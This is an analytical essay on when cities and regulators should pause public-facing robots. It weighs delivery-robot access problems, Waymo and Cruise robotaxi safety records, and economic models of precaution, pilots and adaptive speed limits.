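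Serve responded in Chicago that a robot is an option for the customer and "not a mandate". That is true for the customer, but pedestrians can't choose whether they encounter the robot.

A more serious difficulty is that many technologies people now accept, such as bicycles and phones that can film pedestrians, arrived without a vote. Some useful ones might never have arrived if they had needed permission first. But cars also arrived without a vote, and they pushed pedestrians off most of the street, so this history doesn't show that skipping the vote works out well.

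The better reply is that a fleet differs from a personal possession. Someone pushing a pram uses the pavement as a member of the public, while a company with 30 carts uses it as business premises. Cities commonly require a permit for café tables or a food stall, and few people think this stifles restaurants. San Francisco applied the same rule to shared electric scooters in 2018, ordering companies to take them off the streets until they had permits. For commercial fleets, this supports the third step of the argument, but it doesn't support asking residents to approve every new machine.

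### Who gives up the space

Even a fair vote can burden a minority for the majority's benefit, and here the minority is mostly disabled people. A robot 60 centimetres wide on a 1.5-metre pavement leaves 90 centimetres, enough for a wheelchair 70 centimetres wide unless a tree or café chair is also in the way. A person on foot can step off the kerb, but someone in a wheelchair may have to go back to the last ramp. A blind pedestrian may not know that the robot is there. According to Pravda.ru, the Canadian National Institute for the Blind opposed Vancouver's pilot because blind people depend on clear and predictable pavements.

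There are few good measurements of how often this happens. Tu reports in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* that complaints are rare in Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots. Trevor Thomas, who manages the city's programme, says somebody occasionally complains that a robot treated them "brusquely". That is mildly reassuring, but people have to know whom to call to complain, and those who stop using a street aren't counted.

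Tu also quotes Camron Bridgford, who worked on a robot trial in four cities in 2021. She says that missing pavements, poor kerb ramps and bad maintenance were the biggest barriers. If she is right, removing the robots would solve only a small part of the access problem, and charging a fee on each robot to fund new ramps might help wheelchair users more. Washington, D.C. and West Hollywood are already working with robot companies to track pavement problems and raise money.

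The companies also offer data. Coco Robotics (2026) announced that its robots would report obstacles to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people, which warns users aloud about 10 metres before they reach one. The announcement mentions badly parked scooters and construction sites, but not Coco's own robots. The service also helps only people who use the app, though a robot can get in anyone's way.

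A council can agree to robots on behalf of everyone while a few residents bear most of the burden, which is a problem for the consent argument. Rules that keep paths clear should therefore apply however the council votes. Companies should have to show that their robots back up for wheelchairs and move aside for people using white canes, and to collect broken robots quickly. Asatryan pressed for faster responses to breakdowns before she voted for Glendale's pilot.

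### What Glendale got without a halt

Before the March vote, Glendale didn't know who ran the robots. Less than six months later, it had a limit of 60 robots, a requirement for written agreements, and the right to cancel those agreements. City staff might have written these rules anyway, but the robots had been running for over a year without any, and the threat of a moratorium gave both companies a reason to cooperate. Customers lost nothing because the service continued throughout.

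Pedestrians got no relief either, and the delay helped Serve. By July, Serve could cite 20,000 deliveries and 182 businesses, so the council was now deciding whether to take away an existing service. Jessica Marquez, of a Portland neighbourhood association, warned her council of a similar problem with drones, saying it couldn't easily undo an approval. That is a reason to require permission before a fleet arrives, as Vancouver did.

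If the robots are already on the street, the consent argument justifies a short halt. Glendale's timetable suggests that six months is enough to write rules and vote on them, and the halt should lapse if the council hasn't voted by then, so that inaction can't turn it into a ban. The city could use the time to survey 400 randomly chosen residents, which would give a margin of error of about five points, and to pay wheelchair users and blind pedestrians to test the robots on its narrowest pavements. Once the council has considered those results and voted, residents who still dislike the robots need an argument other than consent. Kassakhian offered one at the July meeting, when he said that discouraging people from going out to pick up a meal takes society in the wrong direction.

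## What robotaxi suspensions cost and what they prevent

Suspending delivery robots mostly inconveniences customers, but suspending robotaxis could lead to deaths, because people would have to drive the passengers instead, and human drivers cause crashes too. The strongest objection to pausing any robot that does a person's job is that, if the robot hurts fewer people than the person would, every week of the pause adds injuries.

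Jonathan Adkins runs the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), a group of American state road-safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the number of deaths human drivers cause.

The objection assumes that the robot is safer. Nobody can check that yet for humanoids or talking toys, but it can be checked for at least one robotaxi company.

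### Waymo's record on city streets

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Its 2026 study *Rise of the machines*, led by Eric Teoh, compared Waymo with human drivers in the same cities and years.

Crash records for robotaxis and human drivers are hard to compare because robotaxi companies have to report almost any contact to federal regulators, while people often don't call the police about a scraped bumper. Teoh's team reviewed reports of 736 robotaxi crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 22% qualified. Of the crashes that qualified, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

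Waymo's 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive reports. Waymo's rate is 68% lower. Because 64 is a small number, some of the difference could be luck, but the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate is about 0.99 to 1.63, which is still 60% to 76% below the human rate.

According to Collision Repair Mag, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the company had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which a human driver would be expected to have roughly two crashes.

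Waymo's own comparison is much larger, covering 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. It also claims 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. That is about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58, and the same kind of confidence interval puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

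A third comparison uses insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human-driven ones over 25.3 million miles. The reduction was still 90% against recent human-driven cars with modern safety features, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of it.

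### How far to trust the comparison

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from driverless cars having no passenger to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers driverless crashes from all operators, more than half of which happened with no passenger in the car. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human-driven ones. The driverless share was 44% when the car had a passenger, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

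This weakens the case against a pause less than it seems to. A taxi with a human driver always has at least one person in it, so replacing it with an empty car prevents some injuries. But the injury figures overstate how much better the software drives.

Companies write the crash reports themselves, and Jang also found that in 46% of the crashes where federal data named a police agency, the company's description left the agency out. Jang's method therefore classed those crashes as too minor to report. The IIHS team may have missed crashes for the same reason. But 50 million miles at the human rate would produce about 203 crashes, so the team would have had to miss more than two-thirds of Waymo's crashes to erase the difference.

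Waymo's figures also depend heavily on the human benchmark. Its injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human rate it uses is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If human drivers everywhere were as safe as those in Phoenix, the overall reduction would be about 66% instead of 82%. Waymo adjusts the human rates for the streets its cars use, and raises them because federal researchers estimate that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the overall reduction falls from 82% to about 74%.

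The human benchmark for robotaxis includes drunk and exhausted drivers, but if a city stopped its robotaxis, many passengers would ride with professional drivers, who may be safer than average. Waymo says nobody publishes the data needed to compare robotaxis with ride-hailing drivers.

Insurers aren't fully convinced either. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that an insurers' trade body wants credible data on claim frequency, claim severity and repair costs before its members price automated miles differently.

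These criticisms mostly affect the estimated size of the reduction. Waymo very likely crashes less than the average driver on the streets where it operates, but a reduction of about two-thirds is a safer assumption than 82%. This conclusion can't be extended to robotaxis in general, because the IIHS team had mileage only for Waymo.

### How many crashes a pause adds

If every robotaxi mile becomes a mile with a human at the wheel, the cost of a pause is easy to calculate:

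Extra crashes = (human crash rate − robotaxi crash rate) × robotaxi miles not driven

The IIHS figures differ by 2.78 crashes per million miles (4.06 − 1.28). Waymo said in 2026 that it was driving over 4 million miles a week, so stopping its whole service would add about 11 police-reportable crashes a week, or about 290 over six months. Based on Waymo's own rates, a six-month halt would add about 21 crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

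But human drivers wouldn't replace every mile, because some passengers would walk, take a bus or stay at home. If human drivers replaced half the miles, the halt would add about three crashes a week instead of 11. If they replaced less than about 32% (1.28 ÷ 4.06), the halt would reduce crashes, because there would be less traffic. Such a low share seems unlikely for a taxi service, and the passengers who stayed at home would lose their trips.

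Opponents of slowing frontier AI make a similar argument about lost benefits, which are much harder to count. For robots, the calculation is only as reliable as the crash rates used in it. The three main robotaxi suspensions so far were all responses to problems that those rates don't capture.

### Cruise and the missing part of the video

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

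On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had shown officials the first impact and the stop but not the dragging, which they learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. Lawyers hired by the company later reported that staff had tried to play all of it over poor internet connections but never pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

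Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide within days of the suspension. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. It never resumed driverless rides for the public, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a year later.

Nobody can say reliably how many crashes this suspension caused or prevented, because IIHS had no mileage for Cruise. But the DMV would have had a good reason to act even if Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers on average. Regulators and researchers learn about crashes mainly from the companies, so they can't trust the safety record of a company that leaves out the worst part of a crash. Waymo kept running in San Francisco, so many riders still had a driverless alternative.

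### The Wuhan stall and China's licence freeze

In late March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the streets of Wuhan. The stall temporarily trapped passengers and disrupted traffic but caused no crashes or injuries, according to EFE's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026). In April, Chinese authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences and called for an industry-wide safety review, according to Bloomberg, which cited unnamed sources.

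The freeze kept companies from adding cars, starting trials or entering new cities. Operators outside Wuhan could keep their existing fleets running, but in Wuhan the review also took hundreds of cars off the streets.

Regulators finished the review in late June and gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), and Wuhan residents have posted videos of Apollo Go cars driving again since early July. In October, the carmaker Xpeng received a licence to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

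The stall caused no crashes, but human taxi drivers don't all stop at the same moment, and a hundred stranded cars could block ambulances during a fire or flood. A crash rate averages over separate accidents, so it may not reflect a rare fault that affects every car at once.

Freezing a fleet's growth also removes far fewer miles of driving than stopping the fleet. Suppose a fleet the size of Waymo's were growing by 2% a week. A 12-week freeze would reduce its driving by about 7 million miles, while stopping every car for 12 weeks would reduce it by 48 million. At Waymo's claimed injury rates, the freeze would lead to about 21 extra injury crashes and the full stop to about 149. Both figures for the freeze would be higher if the fleet never caught up with its earlier plans.

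Outsiders can't tell what China's freeze fixed, because by late July neither the government nor Baidu had published details of the cause of the stalls. The freeze also held back every company, including those whose cars had not stalled.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software fix. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones* that rides resumed in late July.

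The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Dnistran reports in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* that the police had slowed the traffic so that debris could be cleared, and that the human drivers stayed behind them.

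On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways, for both testing and rides. Waymo then stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Its cars still run on city streets, where they make more than half a million trips a week.

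The halt still appeared to be in force at the start of December. Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 cars, but TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that the only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways while engineers work on a permanent fix.

Neither the IIHS study nor Waymo's own comparison includes freeways, so they don't show whether California's freeway ban keeps out a car that would prevent injuries there. Nobody outside the company knows the safety gain to put into the formula.

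Waymo's safety gain on city streets can't be used to estimate its gain on freeways. Waymo compares its injury crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance, and the largest reductions are in types of crashes that are rare on freeways.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
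| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact with another vehicle | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The first three rows account for more than 60% of the injury crashes that Waymo says it prevented. Freeways have no ordinary intersections and few people on foot or on bicycles. The smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes, which can happen on any road. In most of these, the other car hits the Waymo. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were the striking vehicle only about 12% as often as they were struck (95% confidence interval 5% to 23%), while human drivers struck and were struck equally often. But being hit from behind is much more dangerous on a freeway, because a car at 105 km/h has about seven times as much energy as it does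 at 40 km/h.

Waymo may still turn out to be safer than people on freeways, since it does well at avoiding sideways and single-vehicle crashes. But American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and freeways have fewer, so by the rule of three, a fleet would need at least 250 million freeway miles without a death to show that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo reported only about 100 million new driverless miles in the first half of 2026. Injury crashes are more common, so Waymo could compare its rate of those with human drivers' much sooner if it published its freeway mileage.

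The DMV also acted on near misses, which a crash rate leaves out. Waymo counted 11 entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision. With so few cases, the true chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as 24%. Road workers stand in those lanes and didn't choose to share them with a robotaxi. Passengers can also be at risk. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade says his Waymo sped through a construction zone in May with police behind it, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

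The best argument for the ban is that Waymo had already tried to fix the problem and did not stop it. Three of the 11 entries came on 9 November, three days after the company changed where its cars could drive to reduce their exposure to closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Federal investigators are also looking into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses on city streets. Most of those violations came after the company said it had installed a fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

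The DMV said it imposed the ban because of repeated entries into work zones. On that account, the ban was not one of the "overreactions caused by a single viral video" that Adkins warned against in July, though a video of the Interstate 280 incident spread widely before the ban became public. The DMV also kept the ban narrow by leaving the city service alone, where the evidence of a benefit is strong. The condition for lifting the ban is reasonable too, since Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and it can keep testing on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel.

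California could make the condition more exact by specifying the test. For example, Waymo could drive past several hundred staged lane closures on a test track, with cones in odd places and officers giving hand signals, then repeat this on real freeways with a person ready to take over. Once service resumed, the state could also require Waymo to publish its freeway miles and every entry into a closed lane.

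### Who gains and who loses from delay

Some people want robotaxis stopped to protect drivers' jobs, however safely the cars drive. In 2024, taxi drivers in Wuhan protested that Apollo Go's cheap rides were taking their customers, and China reportedly stopped issuing new permits for a time afterwards. A software update that made robotaxis safer wouldn't resolve that complaint, because safer robotaxis would attract more passengers and put more drivers out of work.

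In the United States, unions tend to argue on safety grounds. The California Teamsters, which represents professional drivers, wants the state to revoke Waymo's licence and cites a "growing list of red flags", according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026). The president of a truckers' association made a similar complaint about relaxed rules for driverless trucks in Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Both groups have jobs to protect, but they could still be right about the danger to road crews.

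Fairly few jobs are at stake in Waymo's service so far. A driver who completes two rides an hour for 40 hours a week handles 80 trips, so Waymo's half a million weekly trips would take roughly 6,000 full-time drivers. Some of those trips wouldn't happen without Waymo, so the number of lost jobs is probably lower. By the IIHS rates, stopping the service for a year would add as many as 580 police-reportable crashes, or about one for every 11 full-time drivers.

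Drivers and the companies that depend on them would gain from that delay. Passengers would lose, especially blind people and others who can't drive, and so would anyone hurt in the extra crashes. Workers in the robotaxi industry would lose too, as Cruise's staff did. Investors evidently thought the Chinese freeze was costly, because shares in Baidu and two rival robotaxi companies rose on the day news broke that permits were being issued again.

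The drivers' losses are real, but a pause is a poor remedy because it only postpones them. A $2 charge on each Waymo trip would raise about $52 million a year, or more than $8,000 for each of the 6,000 drivers, without putting any passengers back into cars that crash more often. A cap on how fast fleets grow would also give drivers time to retire or retrain, and would cause far fewer extra crashes than a full stop.

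## How to weigh known benefits against unforeseen harms

Regulators can use crash rates to estimate the safety benefits lost in a robotaxi suspension. They have no such data for unforeseen harm, the fourth reason for pausing public-facing robots.

There are real examples. Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators and spray cans for decades and thought them unusually safe. In the 1970s the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland discovered that these chemicals destroy the ozone layer. The argument for pausing robots builds on cases like this:

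1. Some technologies that seemed safe turned out to cause serious harm that nobody had foreseen.
2. Robots among the public are new, so they may do the same.
3. By the time anyone notices such a harm, it may be too late to undo it.
4. So robots should stay away from the public until people know more.

The premises are plausible, but they are true of nearly every new technology, including those that turned out fine. New technologies also bring unforeseen benefits, which a pause delays. The bigger problem, which Hinduja raised about toys, is that the conclusion assumes people will know more if they wait. If a harm shows up only in use, a pause that stops use also prevents people from finding it.

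### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a wider version of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, society can still change it easily but knows too little about its effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* as writing that once the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". By then companies have invested in the technology and customers have arranged their lives around it. This happened on a small scale in Glendale, where local businesses were already using delivery robots when the council debated rules for them.

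*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that history refutes the extreme version of the dilemma, in which nobody can ever control a technology in time. Industrial countries have cut many kinds of pollution and made flying very safe. One reason is that new technologies often cause familiar kinds of harm. For example, engineers may not know how a new factory process will develop, but they know how its smoke affects lungs.

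By that reasoning, a falling humanoid robot is a poor example of unforeseen harm, because anyone who knows its weight and height can calculate the danger before the first one is sold. The article finds that regulators struggle more when the harm works through a newly discovered mechanism, as with ozone, or when it depends on how people respond to the technology, as with smartphones and teenagers' social lives. Talking toys are more like smartphones, since nobody can calculate from a toy's design how a child will feel about it after a year.

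The article also describes pauses that gave people time to learn. In the 1970s, biologists stopped some early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because some feared that a modified organism might escape and spread. Experts assessed the danger, laboratories adopted tighter safety rules, and the research resumed without the feared disaster. According to the article, this may have been luck. But the biologists could at least investigate the risk without releasing modified organisms, and not every harm can be studied so safely in advance.

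### Weak and strong precaution

Governments often deal with uncertain harms by appealing to the precautionary principle, which has a weak form and a strong one.

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which more than 175 countries signed in 1992. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for doing nothing, but somebody still has to decide whether pausing a city's delivery robots would be cost-effective.

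Strong forms of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a technology. In January 1998, 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on such a statement. The strongest forms would forbid an activity until its proponents had shown it was safe.

A strong rule, which pauses robots until companies prove them safe, can work for a named harm. For example, a company can use a dummy to test whether its robot would injure someone by falling on them. But no company can prove that its robot has no harmful effects that nobody has thought of, so a pause that required such proof would never end.

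The strong form also undermines itself, because a pause can have unforeseen harms too. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan evacuated the surrounding towns. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the disruption killed roughly fifty ill and elderly people, while the projected number of deaths from radiation rounds to zero. The evacuation may still have been right, since the article credits it with keeping people's exposure low. But the strong form would have ruled it out, because no one could have proved in advance that it was harmless.

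The same article compares nuclear power with coal. Illness from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010. The Chernobyl disaster killed about 35 people quickly, and about 4,000 more are expected to die early from cancer. A country that paused its nuclear stations as a precaution and burned more coal instead could easily have more deaths. Similarly, halting robotaxis in a city where they crash less than human drivers could lead to more crashes.

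So a regulator has to compare the harm a pause might prevent with the harm it might cause.

### A rule for one pause

Suppose a regulator can allow a new robot now or pause it for one period, say a year. The robot has a chance p of being harmful. If it is harmful, one period of use causes an irreversible loss L, and the regulator then withdraws it. If it is harmless, it yields a benefit b in every period of use. During a pause, researchers have a chance q of finding out whether the robot is harmful. If they don't find out, the regulator allows it anyway.

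| | Robot is harmful (chance p) | Robot is harmless (chance 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it now | Lose L | Gain b now, plus later benefits |
| Pause and learn the truth (chance q) | Lose nothing | Later benefits only |
| Pause and learn nothing (chance 1 − q) | Lose L | Later benefits only |

The later benefits are the same in all three rows, so they cancel out. Pausing helps only if the robot is harmful and researchers find out, which saves an expected q·p·L. It costs b if the robot was harmless all along, an expected (1 − p)·b. Pausing is therefore better when:

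q·p·L > (1 − p)·b

For example, if the chance of harm is 5%, the loss is $200 million and the chance of learning the truth is 50%, the left side is 0.5 × 0.05 × 200, or $5 million. Dividing by 0.95 shows that pausing pays if the robot's benefit is below about $5.3 million a year. The pause is worth $1.2 million more than allowing the robot at once if the benefit is $4 million, and $4.5 million less if the benefit is $10 million.

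If q is zero, the left side is zero and the pause is never worthwhile, however large the loss. This is a serious problem for the argument from unforeseen harm, because a pause is unlikely to reveal a harm that shows up only in use. California's toy moratorium looks like it has a low q, since it doesn't require anyone to study anything.

But q isn't always zero, even for harms that nobody has named. As with California's toys, researchers can still study the robots that people already own and those in places without a pause.

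The rule also assumes that the regulator would allow the robot after an inconclusive pause. In the example, allowing it makes sense only if the later benefits outweigh the expected loss of $10 million (0.05 × 200). At $4 million a year, the robot would have to stay in use for at least three more years. A regulator who would keep the robot off the market after an inconclusive pause has imposed a ban that lasts until somebody proves it safe, and needs to defend it as a ban.

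### Why waiting can be worth something

The idea behind the rule comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, started from the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as if it were certain. They considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. An owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but can't make developed land wild again. Preserving it therefore has extra value if people may learn more about what it is worth. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

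Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, and in the rule above it equals q·p·L. The regulator would have little reason to wait if a robot were harmful but its damage could be fully repaired.

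The OECD adds that costs can be irreversible too, as when somebody buys a fishing boat that is no use for anything else. A company that has built a factory for talking toys will press hard to keep selling them, which is a reason to pause early. But a pause can also do irreversible damage. Cruise never reopened its driverless service to the public after its suspension, and while safer robotaxis sit in a depot, human drivers may kill pedestrians who would otherwise have lived. The rule counts what people lose by waiting only as b, so if that loss includes deaths, b has to be large enough to reflect them.

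Arrow and Fisher's argument also assumes that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land, as Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*. That is reasonable for a valley, which biologists can study while it is still wild, and for the force of a robot's fall, which engineers can measure in a laboratory. It is much less reasonable for a child's attachment to a toy. When information comes from use, some use is valuable for the information it provides, which suggests a trial.

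### When a pilot is better than a pause

Suppose the regulator lets a fraction f of the eventual users have the robot for one period. This pilot has probability r of showing whether the robot is harmful. The loss is proportional to the number of people exposed, so if the robot is harmful, a pilot with 5% of the users causes 5% of the loss that a full release would cause over the same period.

Compared with a pause, the pilot has an expected cost of f·p·L, because it exposes some people to a robot that may be harmful. It changes the chance of discovering the truth from q to r, which is worth (r − q)·p·L. The pilot's users also get the benefit for that period if the robot is harmless, worth f·(1 − p)·b. The pilot is therefore better when:

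(r − q − f)·p·L + f·(1 − p)·b > 0

The second term is always positive, so the pilot is better than a pause whenever r is at least f + q, meaning that the pilot raises the chance of learning the truth by at least the share of users it puts at risk. For example, if a pause has a 10% chance of settling the question, a pilot with 5% of users is better if its chance is at least 15%.

The table below uses the earlier numbers (p = 0.05, L = 200, b = 4) and a pilot with 5% of users. The values of q and r are invented to show how the answer depends on where the information comes from. The last two columns show the gain over allowing the robot immediately, in millions of dollars.

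| Kind of harm | q (pause) | r (pilot) | Gain from a pause | Gain from a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers can find it in a laboratory, such as a dangerous fall | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| It takes months of ordinary use to appear, such as a child's dependence on a toy | 0.05 | 0.5 | −3.3 | 0.9 |
| It appears only when the robots are everywhere, such as crowded pavements | 0.05 | 0.05 | −3.3 | −3.6 |

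For a dangerous fall, regulators would learn nothing from a trial in homes that they could not learn in a laboratory, so the trial would put people at risk for no reason. For dependence, the pilot is better than allowing the toy at once, which is better than the pause. For crowded pavements, neither a pause nor a small pilot is justified on these numbers, and a regulator who wants to catch that kind of harm has to monitor the fleet as it grows.

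*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) supports a similar approach with a model. A regulator first decides whether to release an algorithm immediately or test it under controlled conditions. After a test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In the model, this achieves the best outcome for society, while taxes on the expected damage don't, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each one believes.

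The pilot rule fails if the loss isn't proportional to exposure. An engineered virus that escaped from one laboratory could infect everyone, so a small trial would risk nearly the whole loss. The trial would be better than a pause only if its few users benefited enormously. That is a good reason to stop such experiments altogether while experts assess the danger, as the biologists did. The self-replicating machines that Bill Joy feared would need a pause rather than a pilot for the same reason. Today's public-facing robots come closest to this risk when one software fault reaches a whole fleet, so a pilot should run on separate software.

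### How slowly should a risky technology spread?

A pause and a pilot are single decisions, but a technology usually spreads over years. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) worked out how fast a technology that may turn out to be dangerous should spread through an economy.

In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, which would strike at a random time and leave some of the sectors that have switched unable to switch back. A more capable technology would do more damage. As long as no disaster occurs, society slowly becomes more confident that none is coming.

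A sector should switch once its extra output exceeds its expected loss from a disaster. That expected loss is the chance of a disaster at that moment, times the chance that the sector couldn't switch back, times the value of the later output lost and the damage done. This resembles the pause rule, except that the chance of harm falls with each year that passes without a disaster. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first.

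Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance that a sector using the new technology can't switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, every sector should have switched after about 40 years. By their formula, no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years, and about half should have switched by year 35. By then, the estimated chance of disaster has fallen from 20% to about 4%.

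Their most surprising result is that a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly if the possible damage is large. With growth of 3.8% instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. This is because the damage grows faster too, and so much of the benefit lies far in the future that a few years' delay hardly matters. If the damage is smaller than the technology's own output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

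Left to themselves, companies would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector could fully correct this. If that is too complicated, the government could let low-risk sectors choose when to adopt the technology and make high-risk ones wait until a set date, which would still be better than no regulation.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge. Their starting probability of 20% is a guess, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. Using 5% instead cuts the time to full adoption from just over 40 years to about 24. They also assume the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting loses almost nothing at first. Delaying a robotaxi that already prevents injuries on city streets would forgo benefits from the start. Finally, they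 treat society as neutral towards risk, which is a poor fit for human extinction, so economists model extinction separately.

The model also fits most public-facing robots poorly. It gives no reason to wait if every sector can switch back after a disaster, because the expected loss is then zero. Its reasons for going slowly apply less to delivery carts, which a city can order off its streets in a day, than to toys, because a year of a child's attachment can't be undone.

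Like Arrow and Fisher, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns as time passes, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) instead allow learning from both use and waiting. Expanding a technology teaches people more but is irreversible. Waiting is safer but delays the benefits.

They propose a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as new information arrives. They prove that this "adaptive speed limit" gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know what a company has learned or how willing it is to take risks. The proof assumes that companies are more willing to gamble than society is. Such a company will usually expand up to the limit. If it expands more slowly, it has probably learned something worrying, and society gains from its caution.

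They also show that, among policies with this guarantee, it is the only one a regulator would never later have a reason to abandon. That matters because a regulator may be tempted to drop a strict rule when a service is popular.

A speed limit would catch the third kind of harm in the table better than a single pilot would. Glendale's cap of 30 robots per company would become a speed limit if the council reviewed it every few months and raised it only if the narrowest pavements were still passable. But the model gives no number for the limit, and Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say who should set it or how to enforce it.

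### What the rule leaves out

The pause rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. A company and its customers may receive most of b while pedestrians or children suffer L. A council could allow for this by counting losses to people who never chose the robot at double their size. In the first example, this raises the benefit below which a pause is worthwhile from $5.3 million to about $10.5 million a year. A company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage gives losses less weight, and would pause voluntarily only if the benefit were below about $0.5 million. The correct weight is a moral question, and a council should state the one it uses.

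The rule also covers only one pause. If a pause is worthwhile but reveals nothing, the same calculation justifies another, as long as the chance of learning hasn't changed. In practice the chance usually falls, because researchers do the quick studies first. With a benefit of $4 million, another year's pause is worthwhile only while it has at least a 38% chance of settling the question (3.8 ÷ 10). Regulators can use this threshold to decide when to end a pause. Before extending one, they should name the study they are waiting for and say how likely it is to give an answer.

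Waiting may help even if nobody learns anything about the danger, as long as someone is using the time to reduce it. For example, engineers might invent a safer way for a humanoid to fall. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to include this, and a regulator can do the same with the pause rule by letting q include the chance that somebody fixes the problem.

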